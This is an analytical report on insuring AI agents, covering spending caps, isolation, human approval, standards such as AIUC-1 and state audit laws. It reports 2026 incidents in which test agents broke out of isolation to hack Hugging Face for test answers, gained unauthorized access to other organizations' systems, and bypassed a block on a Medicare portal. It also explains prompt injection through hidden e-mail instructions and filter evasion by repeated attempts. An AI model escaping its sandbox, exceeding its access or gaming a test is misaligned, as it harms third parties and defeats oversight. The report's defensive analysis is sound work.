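Constraint design restricts a system's permissions, reach and spending to limit the damage a failure can cause. For example, an agent that can send $2 million in one transfer can do all its damage before anyone responds to an alarm. To prevent that loss, a firm has to set a limit in advance on how much the agent can send.

Training makes a model more likely to behave well, and constraints limit what it can do when it doesn't. For example, a company can train its purchasing agent to recognize fake invoices, and the agent will then pay fewer of them. If the company also gives the agent a bank account that blocks payments above $10,000, that limit holds even when the agent makes a mistake or a criminal deceives it.

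The limit has to be enforced outside the model, for example by a bank, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction never to spend more than $10,000. Such a limit is also much easier for an insurer to check than good behavior. In the testing example, 3,000 tests without a failure still left room for a failure rate of 0.1%, whereas a single attempt to pay $10,001 shows whether the bank refuses it. The insurer then needs to know only that the agent has no other account to pay from and that nobody will raise the limit later.

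### What each constraint does to losses

| Constraint | How it works | Frequency of losses | Size of losses | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its task requires | Lower | Lower | Little effect |
| Cap per action | The bank or software refuses anything larger | Little effect | Lower | Little effect |
| Aggregate limit | The total for a day or month cannot exceed a set amount | Little effect | Lower, even if an error repeats | Limits each firm's share of a common failure |
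| Isolation | The system can reach few other systems, or none | Lower | Lower | Lower, because faults spread less |
| Human approval | A person must confirm irreversible acts | Lower | Lower | Lower, if approvers judge independently |
| Automatic halt | Software stops the agent at a warning sign | Little effect | Lower | Lower, but many agents may stop at once |

Least privilege matters most when an agent misuses access that its owner gave it. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No outsider attacked and the agent had permission to be in the network, so a cyber policy written for break-ins may not pay. If the agent could only report flaws, and only on one system, the same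 failure would expose much less data.

Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. A firm might run a separate copy of an agent for each customer, so that the copy serving one customer cannot read another's files. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also proposes firewalls between companies' agents, which would stop malicious instructions from passing between businesses.

Human approval is practical for a small number of irreversible actions. If an agent makes 20,000 payments a year and 200 of them exceed $10,000, reviewing each large payment for two minutes would take a person less than seven hours a year. Reviewing all 20,000 would take 667 hours, and someone who has approved thousands of correct payments in a row will probably stop reading them carefully. An insurer could use records from the model's provider to check whether the agent stops for approval.

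Firms can also make some irreversible acts reversible. If the software keeps deleted files for 30 days and the bank holds payments to new recipients overnight, people have time to find a mistake before it becomes permanent.

### A $10,000 cap

Suppose a company's purchasing agent makes 100 errors a year. Of these, 99 cost $500 each and one costs $1 million. The company then caps each payment at $10,000, and in the worst case the large error still costs the full $10,000:

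> without the cap: 99 × $500 + $1,000,000 = $1,049,500
>
> with the cap: 99 × $500 + $10,000 = $59,500

With the cap, the agent makes as many errors as before, but they cost 94% less. The total also becomes easier to predict. If the $1 million error happens once a year on average, more than a third of years will have none, and some will have two or three. An insurer that saw only a year without one would estimate the annual cost at $49,500, about a twentieth of the true average. With the cap, the same insurer would underestimate it by only $10,000.

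A policy limit of $10,000 would protect the insurer as well as the cap on payments does, but the cap also prevents the other $990,000 in losses, which the company or its victims would otherwise bear.

Companies have to make some payments above $10,000, and they usually let a person approve these exceptions. If that person catches nine bad payments in ten, the expected cost of the large error is $100,000 and the year's total is $149,500. That is still a large improvement, but the exceptions account for most of the remaining cost.

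Software can also repeat a mistake much faster than a clerk can. If the agent has the wrong bank details for a supplier and makes 1,000 payments of $10,000 before anyone notices, the loss is

> 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million

This is ten times the loss that the cap was meant to prevent, even though every payment was within the cap. The company therefore needs an aggregate limit as well. If the agent could pay any one recipient no more than $50,000 in total, the repeated error would cost at most $50,000, and the company's errors for the year would cost $99,500.

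An aggregate limit works much better if it stops the agent until someone has investigated. In the earlier example of the online retailer whose agent answers questions about refunds, a bad update to the foundation model added $90,000 of improper refunds over a month, or $3,000 a day. Suppose refunds normally total $400,000 a month and the retailer sets a daily limit 10% above the daily average. After the update, the agent reaches the limit about nine-tenths of the way through the day, having granted about $2,700 of extra improper refunds.

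If the limit resets at midnight, this happens every day and the extra loss for the month is about $81,000, so the limit achieves very little. If the agent stays off until a person finds the fault, the loss stops at $2,700. For an insurer covering 400 such retailers on the same model, keeping the agent off reduces the total loss from about $32 million to $1.1 million, even though the faulty update still reaches all of them.

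Refunds vary from day to day, and a limit only 10% above the average would shut the agent down after every holiday, so the retailer will want a higher limit. But if the limit were 25% above the average, the agent would never reach it on an average day, even with the bad update, which raises total refunds by only 22.5%.

A cap also limits only what it measures. Under a spending cap, an agent can still take the whole business offline by failing to pay a $300 fee to renew the company's web address, or send a customer list to the wrong person.

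### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

The case for a constraint over a trained defense is clearest for data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and the ability to send information out.

A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page or e-mail as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An agent asked only to summarize a stranger's e-mail may therefore follow instructions hidden in it.

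Willison lists cases in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Slack and others, mostly found by researchers. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave, which removed one of the three capabilities. A vendor cannot do this for a customer who unknowingly combines all three by connecting individually harmless tools from different companies.

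The alternative is a filter that tries to detect malicious instructions. Vendors often claim that such products catch about 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

> 1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts. This gives 64% for 20 attempts and 99.4% for 100. A filter that catches 99% still gives an attacker a better than even chance after 69 attempts, and sending another e-mail costs almost nothing.

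Filter failures may also lead to many claims at once, which is particularly bad for insurers. If 1,000 policyholders use the same filter, a message that gets past it at one of them will probably get past it at the others.

Removing a capability protects the data no matter how the attacker words the message. Each choice has a cost, as an assistant that handles a company's e-mail illustrates:

| Capability removed | What the assistant can still do | What the company gives up |
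|---|---|---|
| Private data | Read incoming mail and send standard replies | Answers that draw on customer records |
| Untrusted content | Search the company's records and send reports | Reading mail from outsiders |
| Outside communication | Read mail and records, and draft replies | Automatic sending |

The last option is probably the least disruptive for most companies, since an employee can send the drafts. But the employee has to read them first, and the company must make sure that the agent has no other means of outside communication, because many ordinary software functions send information to other computers. Removing outside communication also prevents only theft. A malicious e-mail could still cause the agent to delete records or write a misleading summary.

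Some designs keep all three capabilities but restrict how they interact. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions CaMeL, a technique that separates the steps an agent will take from the data it reads, so that text in an e-mail cannot add new steps. The report contrasts such guarantees with detection that a creative attacker can get around, and recommends that insurers charge less for the stronger defense. It also notes that strong controls may be excessive where little is at stake. A defense that costs $40,000 a year and removes a 2% annual chance of theft would save a bank facing a $20 million loss an expected $400,000 a year, but would save a shop with records worth $100,000 only $2,000.

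Leung and colleagues describe the combination as a matter of "controls, not coverage". None of the 26 insurance items in their study expressly covers or excludes it, although it makes several of the threats they list exploitable. They find that it only partly meets four of the six conditions of insurability. An insurer that simply charged more for such an agent would be taking premiums for a weakness the customer could remove, often cheaply.

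Leung and colleagues advise insurers to use the configuration to decide whom to cover and on what conditions before trying to price it separately. They do not claim that the resulting losses are uninsurable. A deployer that has removed one capability could then buy ordinary cover for whatever data theft remains possible. This advice seems right, but the scoring is too generous in treating the threat as independent across policyholders. When researchers find such a weakness in a widely used office assistant, every company that uses the assistant is exposed until the vendor fixes it.

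### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission. These incidents are useful tests of constraint design because the developers had more expertise than almost any deployer.

| Incident | Limit the developer relied on | Reported harm | Who would probably pay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | A test environment without direct internet access | Agents entered its systems and took test answers | Hugging Face or its cyber insurer |
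| Three organizations, disclosed by Anthropic in July | Correct configuration of the tests | Unauthorized access | Each organization or its cyber insurer |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, June | Apparently the agent's respect for a refusal | Access to statistics and internal file names | The Australian government |

OpenAI (2026) tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop the models from attempting attacks, so that the test would show their full ability. It relied instead on isolation, with one narrow connection for installing software. The models found a way through that connection, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

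Turning off the safeguards was reasonable for this purpose, but it made safety depend more on isolation. Suppose two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If half the failures of one barrier also defeat the other, both fail once in 200 cases, which is half the failure rate of a single barrier.

PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three other organizations' systems. These cases came from misconfigured evaluations. A well-designed constraint doesn't help if someone sets it up wrongly, so an insurer needs to test the installation as well as read the design.

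In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicine during an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on June 18 the agent bypassed a block on some of the portal's information. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The portal's design helped limit the impact, because the portal was separate from Medicare's main systems and held no personal records.

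The delay was more serious than the loss. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI noticed the activity in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the incident, by e-mailing a public mailbox. The government had not noticed the activity itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. The same behavior on a portal with patient records could have caused large losses during those 84 days.

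As of August, the developers' incidents had caused no reported damage, according to Reuters, but the victims still faced the costs of investigating and repairing their systems. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the UK law firm Stewarts expects many victims' cyber policies to cover such incidents, because these policies typically cover unauthorized access whether a person or software is responsible. They may pay for investigation, data recovery, lost income and claims from the victim's customers. The victim's insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer.

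The developer's own cover is much less certain. A cyber policy may cover harm to others only if the incident meets the policy's definition of a "system failure", which is hard to argue when an agent was acting on somebody else's systems. Errors and omissions insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the policyholder. If a developer left out an obvious constraint, the victim can point to that omission as the wrongful act. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, it may owe nothing under negligence law, in which case the victim or its insurer bears the loss. Under strict liability, a careful developer could owe damages and still struggle to claim on a policy that requires a wrongful act.

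According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, no policy wording specifies whether the developer or the deployer is liable when an agent exceeds its limits. This gap is less of a problem than it sounds, because courts decide who is liable and the policy determines only whether an insurer pays. In the OpenAI cases, one company was also both the developer and the deployer.

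The incidents also show which underwriting questions are worth asking. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, what access controls keep the system within its scope, and whether the firm has written down what the system must not do. The question about access controls is the most useful if the insurer asks for proof. A written prohibition does not stop an agent, although it helps to show after a loss that the firm was careless or that an employee broke the rules.

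### Circuit breakers across many firms

Most constraints protect individual firms. An insurer also faces accumulation risk, because thousands of agents could fail together while each stays within its own limits. If 10,000 policyholders each have a $50,000 aggregate limit, a common fault could cost them a combined $500 million.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes circuit breakers that would slow down or isolate whole populations of agents when they start to behave abnormally. The idea comes from stock exchanges. In the US, trading generally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to find out what is happening. Existing limits on how often software may call an AI model could serve as a starting point, but firms mainly use them to manage demand on their own services. The report finds very little investment in protecting the market as a whole.

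An exchange can base a circuit breaker on a single index, but no single number shows that AI agents are failing. A sudden surge in payments or in messages between agents might be a good trigger for a fast-spreading fault, but it would not reveal that a model had begun to misread a certain type of contract, because the number of contracts it reads would not change. Circuit breakers are therefore best suited to cascades, in which one agent's failure causes others.

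They also need an operator that can stop agents at many companies. Model providers and cloud companies can stop the agents that use their services, but insurers cannot. A provider may hesitate to do so, since a false alarm would interrupt its customers' business and could lead to lawsuits. Insurers could help by requiring customers to accept such halts in their contracts.

Whether a circuit breaker is worth having depends on how often it stops agents unnecessarily. In the earlier pool of 10,000 policyholders on one foundation model, a fault that occurred in one year out of 100 raised total claims from about $78 million to $2.3 billion. A breaker that prevented half of the increase would save $1.1 billion in the bad year, or $11 million a year on average. If each false alarm cost every policyholder $3,000 in lost sales, or $30 million in total, one false alarm every two years would cost an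 average of $15 million a year, more than the breaker saved in claims.

Including capital changes the calculation. With the breaker, the insurer could hold about $1.1 billion less capital against the bad year. At a 10% return to investors, that would save it $110 million a year, enough to justify the breaker even with three or four false alarms a year. But the insurer would receive the saving while the policyholders bore the interruptions, so the policyholders would have reason to agree only if their premiums fell.

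### Catastrophes and the limits of constraint

Constraints are most dependable against accidents in ordinary business, where the deployer controls what the agent can access. An agent with no connection to a power grid's controls cannot shut down the grid by mistake. Keeping AI systems away from critical equipment may be the cheapest precaution against a large share of catastrophic scenarios.

Constraining a system means giving up some of what it could do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". A developer that accepts such delays may fall behind its competitors, and a deployer whose agent asks permission too often may offer slower service than its competitors. Owners therefore tend to loosen constraints as a system proves reliable, which may be just when they start giving it more valuable work.

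Insurers currently have little financial reason to push for constraints that reduce the largest losses. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while insurers specializing in AI estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those specialist insurers benefit from large estimates, but even if the estimates were ten times too high, the liabilities would still far exceed $50 million. An insurer that pays at most $50 million gains nothing if a constraint reduces the damage from a catastrophe from $10 billion to $1 billion.

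More capable systems are harder to constrain because the limits depend on software, and a model that is better at finding software flaws is more likely to find one in its own enclosure. The Hugging Face case is an example. Developers can give the most capable models fewer connections and use models to search the enclosure for flaws beforehand, but nobody has shown how long these methods will keep working as models improve. An insurer should assume that isolation may fail to contain a model with strong hacking abilities, even if the same isolation contained its predecessor.

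A developer's constraints may not apply to stolen or openly released models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close a customer's account, limit the customer's usage and block dangerous requests. But anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run a copy elsewhere without those constraints.

Open models can still be safe enough to insure in ordinary business. A shop that runs one can give it a $10,000 payment limit, which the bank will enforce regardless of who built the model. But when attackers run an open model, the remaining limits are those that potential victims place on their own systems, such as separate networks, narrow permissions and approval for large transfers. Cyber insurers can make these a condition of cover for all their customers, including those that use no AI themselves.

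## Technical standards and the work of researchers in setting them

An insurer that makes a safeguard a condition of cover has to describe it precisely enough for the customer to install it and for an auditor to check it. A technical standard is a published set of such requirements, which lets many insurers use the same description and, ideally, the same audit.

Suppose a vendor sells a customer service agent to 200 businesses, which buy their insurance from five insurers, and a thorough audit of the agent costs $30,000. Separate audits for each insurer would cost $150,000 in total, while a single audit against a common standard that all five accept would cost $30,000, or $150 per business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points to a precedent in cyber insurance, where underwriters use the CIS Controls, a published list of security measures, to determine what to verify.

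### What insurers use a standard for

Insurers can write a standard into the policy as well as use it to guide their assessment. Many companies are certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. If a company misstates its certification or lets it lapse, its cyber insurer may dispute a later claim. The risk of a dispute deters customers from installing safeguards for the audit and then switching them off. But it can also leave a loss unpaid because of an unrelated lapse, so a fairer policy would let the insurer refuse a claim only if the missing safeguard contributed to the loss.

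Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, so a widely used standard makes rulings on reasonable care easier to predict. Insurers value that predictability because one ruling can change the expected claims on thousands of policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects US courts to look to the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the US standards institute. In cybersecurity cases, US courts have relied on another NIST framework and rarely on ISO 27001, apparently because NIST's documents are free and come from a government body.

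A certificate will almost never settle a negligence case by itself, because the court must still compare the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would have prevented. The audit records may matter more, because they can show that a firm tested its agent and fixed the faults it found, or that it knew about a fault and did nothing.

Insurers can also make meeting a standard a condition of cover. Trout wants them to require a robust safety and security standard before they issue any AI policy. He notes that cyber insurers came to agree on certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, and infers that some safeguards stay useful even when technology changes quickly. But a firm that needs a certificate only to buy insurance has reason to look for the least demanding auditor, and Trout lists box-ticking among the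 ways this market could go wrong.

### Processes, controls and pass marks

Standards differ in whether they regulate how a company is run, what it installs or how well its product works.

| Type | Example for an agent that answers customers | What the auditor checks | How a risky agent could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management standard | The company has a process for finding and correcting wrong answers | Documents and responsibilities | Staff follow the process, but it catches few errors |
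| Prescriptive control | Software compares every answer with the company's terms | Code and settings | The software is running but misses most errors |
| Performance threshold | The agent gives no more than two wrong answers per 1,000 test questions | Test results | The vendor has tuned the agent to the test |

Performance thresholds are the most useful type of requirement for pricing because the test produces a failure rate, and they let the vendor choose the cheapest way to meet the threshold. They work badly for failures too rare to measure in a test of reasonable length, such as an agent sending $1 million to a criminal. For that risk, a standard does better to prescribe a payment cap. Management requirements cover matters that neither a test nor a software setting would reveal, such as who may shut the agent down at night.

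A threshold is also reliable only when the test questions are secret. If the 1,000 questions are public, a vendor can put the right answers into the agent's instructions and score perfectly, while the agent still answers 2% of real customers' questions incorrectly.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have built a standards body for a new technology before. In 1894, when electrical equipment was causing fires that nobody had much experience with, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that UL's mark became an informal test of whether a product was insurable, and that shops and wholesale buyers began looking for it too.

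No general law required the UL mark. Insurers also helped form the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts the National Electrical Code. The code requires certain equipment to be certified by an approved body such as UL. States and cities then adopted the code as law, which made a private test a legal requirement, but only after buyers and insurers had relied on it for years.

The arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects sparking in a damaged wire, is a later example of the sequence. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it in late 1996, and the code began requiring the device in 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

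*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites this decline as evidence that such standards save lives. They probably do, but we can't tell from the figures how many lives they saved, because the code applied mainly to new wiring, so many older homes never had the device, and home fires with other causes also became less common.

Four years from investigation to requirement would be far too long for AI agents. If the length of the tasks they can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 12 times in four years, growing by a factor of 4,096. The trend may not last, but a standard written at the start of that period would hardly fit the products on sale at the end.

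AI agents also differ from the lamps that UL tested. Every copy of a lamp leaves the factory as UL tested it, but an agent's model may change after the test, and each deployer adds its own documents and tools. Agents also face attackers who look for wording that will make them fail. Failures are harder to recognize in an agent than in a lamp, because the same answer may be right for one retailer and wrong for another.

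### Four standards on hallucination

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares four documents that apply to AI agents. The International Organization for Standardization (not the Insurance Services Office) published ISO 42001 in 2023, the same year NIST released its framework. In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released STAR for AI, and AIUC released AIUC-1.

| Document | What it requires on hallucination | How anyone checks | How often it changes |
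|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | No specific measure; the company must define and document how it verifies its system | Certification audit; testing is compulsory but has no pass mark | Probably every five years |
| NIST framework | Nothing compulsory; it names the risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | No certification | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | No specific measure; a general control covers invalid outputs | Certification audit; testing is compulsory but has no pass mark | Unknown |
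| AIUC-1 | Filters that check answers against source material, and citations for users | Certification audit and outside tests with a pass mark | Quarterly |

The online retailer's agent promised improper refunds in 0.4% of its answers. Under ISO 42001, the retailer would have to document how it tests the agent and run those tests, but it could be certified whatever the failure rate. NIST's supplement on generative AI, which calls hallucination "confabulation", would give the retailer better advice, but following it is voluntary. STAR for AI concentrates on cybersecurity. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that an independent assessment takes place at least once a year, which is useful for finding weak access controls but less useful for measuring how often the agent invents refund terms.

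AIUC-1 is the most demanding of the four on this risk, but the evidence it requires for filters is weak. Prediction Guard's *AI grounding verification* (2026), a guide from a company that sells such filters, quotes this evidence as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". An auditor can see from this that a filter exists but not how many wrong answers it stops. An insurer should therefore give more weight to the results of the outside tests, which AIUC-1 requires every quarter.

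Frequent revision also makes certificates harder to compare. AIUC-1 could change 20 times in the five years between two editions of ISO 42001, so two agents with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements. An insurer has to record which version each customer passed, and a policy that requires the customer to "maintain certification" should state whether this includes requirements added after the policy began. ISO 42001 can go unrevised for longer because it contains so little about any particular technology.

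The four documents can be used together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats ISO 42001 and NIST's framework as foundations, and the other two as ways of turning them into specific controls. A retailer could organize its work around NIST's framework, hoping a court will recognize the framework, and use AIUC-1 to satisfy an insurer.

### A standard with insurance attached

AIUC sells insurance tied to its own standard, AIUC-1, and its staff led the July 2026 report that makes this comparison. The report discloses this conflict of interest, but it says three of its authors work at AIUC, while its author list shows four. It says the other authors reviewed the comparison for accuracy and fairness without taking a position on AIUC-1's merits. It also acknowledges that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

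The comparison uses only the published text of each standard, so readers can check most of it, but it covers what the standards require and not how well certified agents perform. The report's recommendations deserve more caution because AIUC would gain customers from them. The report urges insurers to reward firms that adopt a robust standard, and governments to consider recognizing private standards when they buy AI products.

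Combining a standard with insurance can also be a strength. UL's founders had to pay for fires, so they had good reason to want tests that predicted them. An insurer that pays claims on the agents it certifies has the same incentive. The incentive is much weaker for a firm that earns a commission on policies backed by other insurers, because it gains from every certificate and loses little when a certified agent fails.

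For AIUC-1 certification, BSI, a British certification company, audits the applicant's governance, policies and operational controls, and the applicant's agent undergoes adversarial tests. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and that certification allowed for insurance of the agents its customers deploy. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417, so even a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.7% in each. An ElevenLabs customer's own instructions and documents could also make its agent riskier than the agents tested.

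*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an outside assessment, describes new certifications as claims that earn credibility through repeated scrutiny, and places AIUC-1 at the start of that process.

An insurer would most want to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Finding out requires claims data from many customers, but Leung and colleagues found no published loss history for any product with affirmative AI cover. Suppose certification halves a deployer's yearly chance of a claim, from 2% to 1%. An insurer that followed 500 certified and 500 uncertified deployers for a year would expect five claims from the certified group and ten from the uncertified group, but the certified group would have about a 12% chance of producing at least as many claims as the other. To be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, the insurer would need around 2,300 deployers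 in each group.

Even a clear difference between certified and uncertified firms might only mean that careful firms are more likely to seek certification. Insurers could still use the certificate to identify safer customers and set prices, but the difference would not by itself show that the standard makes AI safer.

### What researchers contribute

Someone has to know how AI systems fail before auditors can have useful requirements to check. This is mostly ordinary technical work, and it starts with definitions.

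Suppose researchers collect 100 wrong answers that retailers' AI agents gave to customers. In 60 the agent contradicted the retailer's terms, in 25 it accurately repeated terms that were out of date, and in 15 it made up a rule for a case the terms don't cover. If a standard defines hallucination as an answer that the source documents don't support, 75 of these answers qualify. The 25 based on outdated terms don't, and a groundedness filter would approve them too. An insurance policy that used the engineers' definition would leave the retailers without cover for those 25 answers.

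AIUC has proposed a wider classification of incidents to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The classification would record the source of the failure, what went wrong, the consequences, how and how quickly someone noticed, and which control prevented or limited the loss. Common categories would let insurers combine their records. Recording which controls worked would be especially valuable because claims files normally contain only cases where controls failed.

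The next job is to design tests that give the same result whoever runs them. If one laboratory's reviewers count 12 failures in 3,000 answers and another's count 30 in the same answers, a vendor will choose the first laboratory. Researchers have to write rules for scoring borderline answers, measure how often reviewers disagree, replace questions once vendors have seen them, and add new attack methods as other researchers publish them.

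Someone must then justify the pass mark. The retailer's agent answers 500,000 questions a year, and each improper refund costs $60. Suppose that cutting the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.2% would cost $40,000 a year, and that cutting it further to 0.1% would cost another $50,000:

> from 0.4% to 0.2%: 0.2% × 500,000 × $60 = $60,000 saved for $40,000
>
> from 0.2% to 0.1%: 0.1% × 500,000 × $60 = $30,000 saved for $50,000

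A pass mark of 0.2% makes sense for this retailer. A shop that gets a tenth as many questions would save only $6,000 from the first improvement, so it should not make the improvement if the cost is the same. An agent that advises patients on doses would need a far stricter mark. To allow for these differences, a standard can have several levels or limit the expected yearly loss instead of the failure rate. Setting the mark where most existing products already pass is easiest, but insurers can learn almost nothing from a certificate that nearly everyone holds.

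Once insurers have claims data, researchers can test whether passing certification predicts fewer claims. A good method is to compare agents that barely passed with agents that barely failed. Their developers are probably about equally careful, so if the certified agents have fewer claims, the certification process is a likely reason. If agents with excellent scores lead to claims at least as often as agents with poor scores, the test is not measuring what makes claims likely.

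There are no past claims from AI catastrophes to compare, so researchers have to build scenarios. The US terrorism insurance program could get insurers to use them. Each year the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers that cover terrorism to model a particular attack, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests choosing one that involves AI. Researchers would have to specify what the attackers obtained from the AI model, which defenses failed, and what kinds of business were hit, in enough detail for each insurer to find the affected policies. The exercise would show an insurer which of its policies would pay out together, though not how likely the attack is. A standard could then require deployers to record any information the insurer found it was missing, such as the name of the model provider.

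Investigations after a loss should also inform the next version of a standard, but investigators who look only at failures can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose 95% of all agents run a groundedness filter, and 80 of the 100 agents that gave costly wrong answers had one. Agents without a filter failed nearly five times as often as those with one, yet an investigator who saw only the 100 failures could conclude that filters are useless. Researchers also need records from agents that did not fail, which vendors and deployers have little reason to share unless an insurer requires it.

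### Who pays for independence

Firms usually pay for their own audits, so they can switch to an auditor that finds fewer problems, as banks could when they paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance. It adds that few if any are certified by the national accreditation service, so their quality probably varies widely.

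The report's solution is for insurers to choose or approve the auditors, because insurers lose money when an audit is wrong. That is an improvement for ordinary losses, but insurers have little reason to fund research on losses that they exclude, that exceed their policy limits or that nobody is legally liable for. Governments, charities or a mutual insurer with much higher limits would have to fund research on catastrophes.

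Researchers who advise on standards often have ties to the companies that use them. The biographies under the article by Trout and colleagues give two examples. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on the board of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and was once its chief operating officer. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, and used to work at Anthropic. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they bring expertise into insurance. They also create a conflict of interest, because AIUC benefits if researchers conclude that AI agents are risky enough to need insurance and that its standard makes them safe enough to insure.

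Disclosure alone does not remove that conflict of interest. It would help more if researchers published their test methods and results, including failed tests, and if a laboratory with no stake in the standard repeated a sample of the tests. Preferably, the income of the people who set a pass mark should not depend on how many products reach it.

### Audit laws in California and Illinois

Three state laws from 2026 set rules for independent checks on AI. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the two California laws, both dated September 9. The governor of Illinois signed the third, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July.

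| Law | Main requirement | Date | Independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations | By January 1, 2028 | Pay may not depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state AI rules must register | From January 1, 2029 | No auditing of one's own work, and no interest likely to impair objectivity |
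| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year | From January 1, 2028 | No financial interest in either direction, and pay may not depend on the result |

SB 813 does not require AI companies to use a verification organization. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can suspend a verification organization for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misstatements in its audit reports.

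AB 1405 covers audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably would not cover an audit that a retailer orders only to satisfy its insurer. The law's most useful provision for insurers requires the audit report to describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. An insurer learns more from these disclosures than from a certificate. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting the law's independence requirements.

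The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of a 2025 version of the bill, explained that the state wanted to be able to identify reliable auditors in case a future law made audits compulsory. At a hearing summarized by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to financial audits, saying business would not work without audited accounts. The California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. The final text only partly answers this objection, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The quality of the audits will therefore depend on whether anyone has written good standards by 2029.

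Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor to check that it has complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

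The Illinois audit resembles a management standard more than a performance test. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with a lax framework could follow it and receive a clean report. The penalties are also small, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

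An insurer could still make good use of the audits by asking for the unredacted report before offering cover. It is less clear whether the insurer could supply the auditor, because the Act's definitions do not cover "financial interest", and a company that would owe the developer hundreds of millions of dollars after an accident might well have one.

### Legal protection for certified firms

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. An early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given a developer with a certified model a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so anyone it injured would have had to prove otherwise. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards. Neither provision survived. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system,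 the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research, as the source of the bill. A Fathom staff member also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which discusses state-licensed verification organizations as a middle ground between writing a standard into law and leaving everything to the courts.

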